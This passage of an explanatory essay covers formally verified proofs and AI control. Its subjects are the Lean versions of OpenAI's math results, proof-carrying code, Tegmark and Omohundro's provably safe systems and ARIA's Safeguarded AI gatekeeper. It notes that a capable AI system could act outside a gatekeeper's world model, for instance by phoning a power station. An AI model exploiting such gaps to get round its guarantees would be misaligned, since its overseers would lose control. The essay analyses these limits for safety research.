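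Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In one place, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker result. They accept that Lean has verified the main theorem and don't say whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

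A mathematician who wants to build on a step in the paper, rather than just use the theorem, can't ignore the mismatch, because Lean may have checked a different step.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, exists in a precise mathematical sense. The company said its models had finished a Lean version on 16 October, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists reviewed it. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) criticizes the announcement for not making clear what "existence" means. Outsiders can't tell what Lean has verified until they can read the formal statement.

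Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether it is new or how the model found it, so claims about those need other evidence. After the August announcement, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems from one prompt as unverified until others can repeat the work.

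### Software that comes with a proof

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program, so the computer's owner doesn't have to trust the programmer.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to use this to control AI systems more capable than people. They divide the work into four steps:

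1. Discover the algorithm or the knowledge it needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets it.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

AI systems would do most of this work, but people would stay in charge of the second step, with AI help. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished programs will generally be ordinary code, as in the rocket example, rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify.

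In 2023, they considered the third and fourth steps the hard ones. Proving has become much easier since then. One benchmark uses problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. According to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a leading AI system solved 49 of 658 of these problems in Lean in April 2025, and another solved 668 of 672 in January 2026. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its models formalised two research results in October 2026, each within a day of finding the proof. Large programs differ from competition problems and research mathematics, but the trend suggests that writing the specification will become a larger share of the difficulty.

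Even a short specification can fail to rule out something its writer wanted to prevent. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A program could meet that specification and still admit a thief who had tricked an employee into revealing her password.

Claims about code can be exact because a program is a mathematical object. Whether a program ever returns an unsorted list depends only on its text and the rules of its programming language. But a proof about the program assumes that the computer follows those rules, and a physical machine can do things that its description leaves out. For example, one evolved circuit used its own board as a radio.

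Tegmark and Omohundro also want machines that won't run without a proof. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would make a sequence only after checking a proof that it was safe. A computer can check exactly whether a sequence matches an entry on a list of known pathogens, but any proof that an unfamiliar sequence is harmless to people has to start from a model of the human body. They are right that no AI can do what is "provably impossible", but the proof rules out only what is impossible in the model.

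### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK research funding agency ARIA, was designed around this dependence. In Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Its parts do three jobs:

- AI systems help experts build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and state which outcomes are unsafe. Teams of people audit the model.
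- AI systems search for a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below some limit. A proof checker, which has itself been formally verified, tests the result.
- Developers train the system that will do the work so that it is easy to verify.

The programme aimed to show this working in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid. Version 1.1 of the plan accepted not only proven limits but also weaker evidence, in the form of estimates that are guaranteed to be right only in the long run. The training for these estimates had to include deliberate attempts to make them fail.

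The guarantee for the real grid can be no better than the model. In general,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

Suppose a certificate shows that the chance of a serious blackout is at most one in a million if the model is right, and engineers think there is a 2 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important. They can then conclude that the overall chance is at most just over 2 per cent. Lowering that limit substantially would require a better model, because a better proof could remove only the one in a million.

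Engineers can make a model less likely to be wrong by making it less specific. For example, they could assume only that tomorrow's demand will be between 30 and 40 gigawatts, and require the proof to hold for every value in that range. Dalrymple wants a modelling language that can express both probabilities and this kind of uncertainty. But wider ranges make it harder to prove anything useful. A capable system might also act through something the model omits, such as a phone call to a power station, so the engineers still have to limit what the system can affect.

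### Which tasks have a usable check

The table compares tasks by what an independent check can establish in 2026, without relying on the AI's goals.

| Task | Can people certify it now? | What the certificate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem that people have stated formally | Yes | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| Finding a timetable or design that meets coded rules | Yes | Harm that the rules don't mention |
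| Writing a small program with a formal specification | Yes, sometimes with great effort | Gaps in the specification, and faults in the computer |
| Controlling a physical system such as a power grid | Only relative to a model | Whether the model includes everything important |
| Designing a new drug | No, only some calculated properties | Its effects on patients, which need trials |
| Recommending a strategy or policy | No, only parts such as the arithmetic | Whether the recommendation is good |
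| Acting as an open-ended agent | No, only fixed limits such as a spending cap | Everything it does within those limits |

Policy advice shows why the lower rows are difficult. Suppose a government asks an AI for a plan to shorten hospital waiting times. A program can check that the costs add up and stay within the budget. But whether the plan would work depends on how doctors and patients respond, which nobody can model accurately enough to support a proof, and its fairness depends on judgements that people disagree about. The government could try the plan in two hospitals first, but that would provide evidence about those hospitals rather than a certificate.

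Companies also have a commercial reason to go beyond certified outputs, because much of what they want from AI is in the lower rows. Dalrymple suggests that AI developers and governments could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if two conditions hold. Making the world safe enough for unrestricted AI would have to take less than 15 years, and the guaranteed systems would have to provide more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Those thresholds come from a simplified game-theoretic model. Even if they are right, the parties might have to forgo most of the value of unrestricted AI for more than a decade, and each would need a way to check that the others were doing the same.
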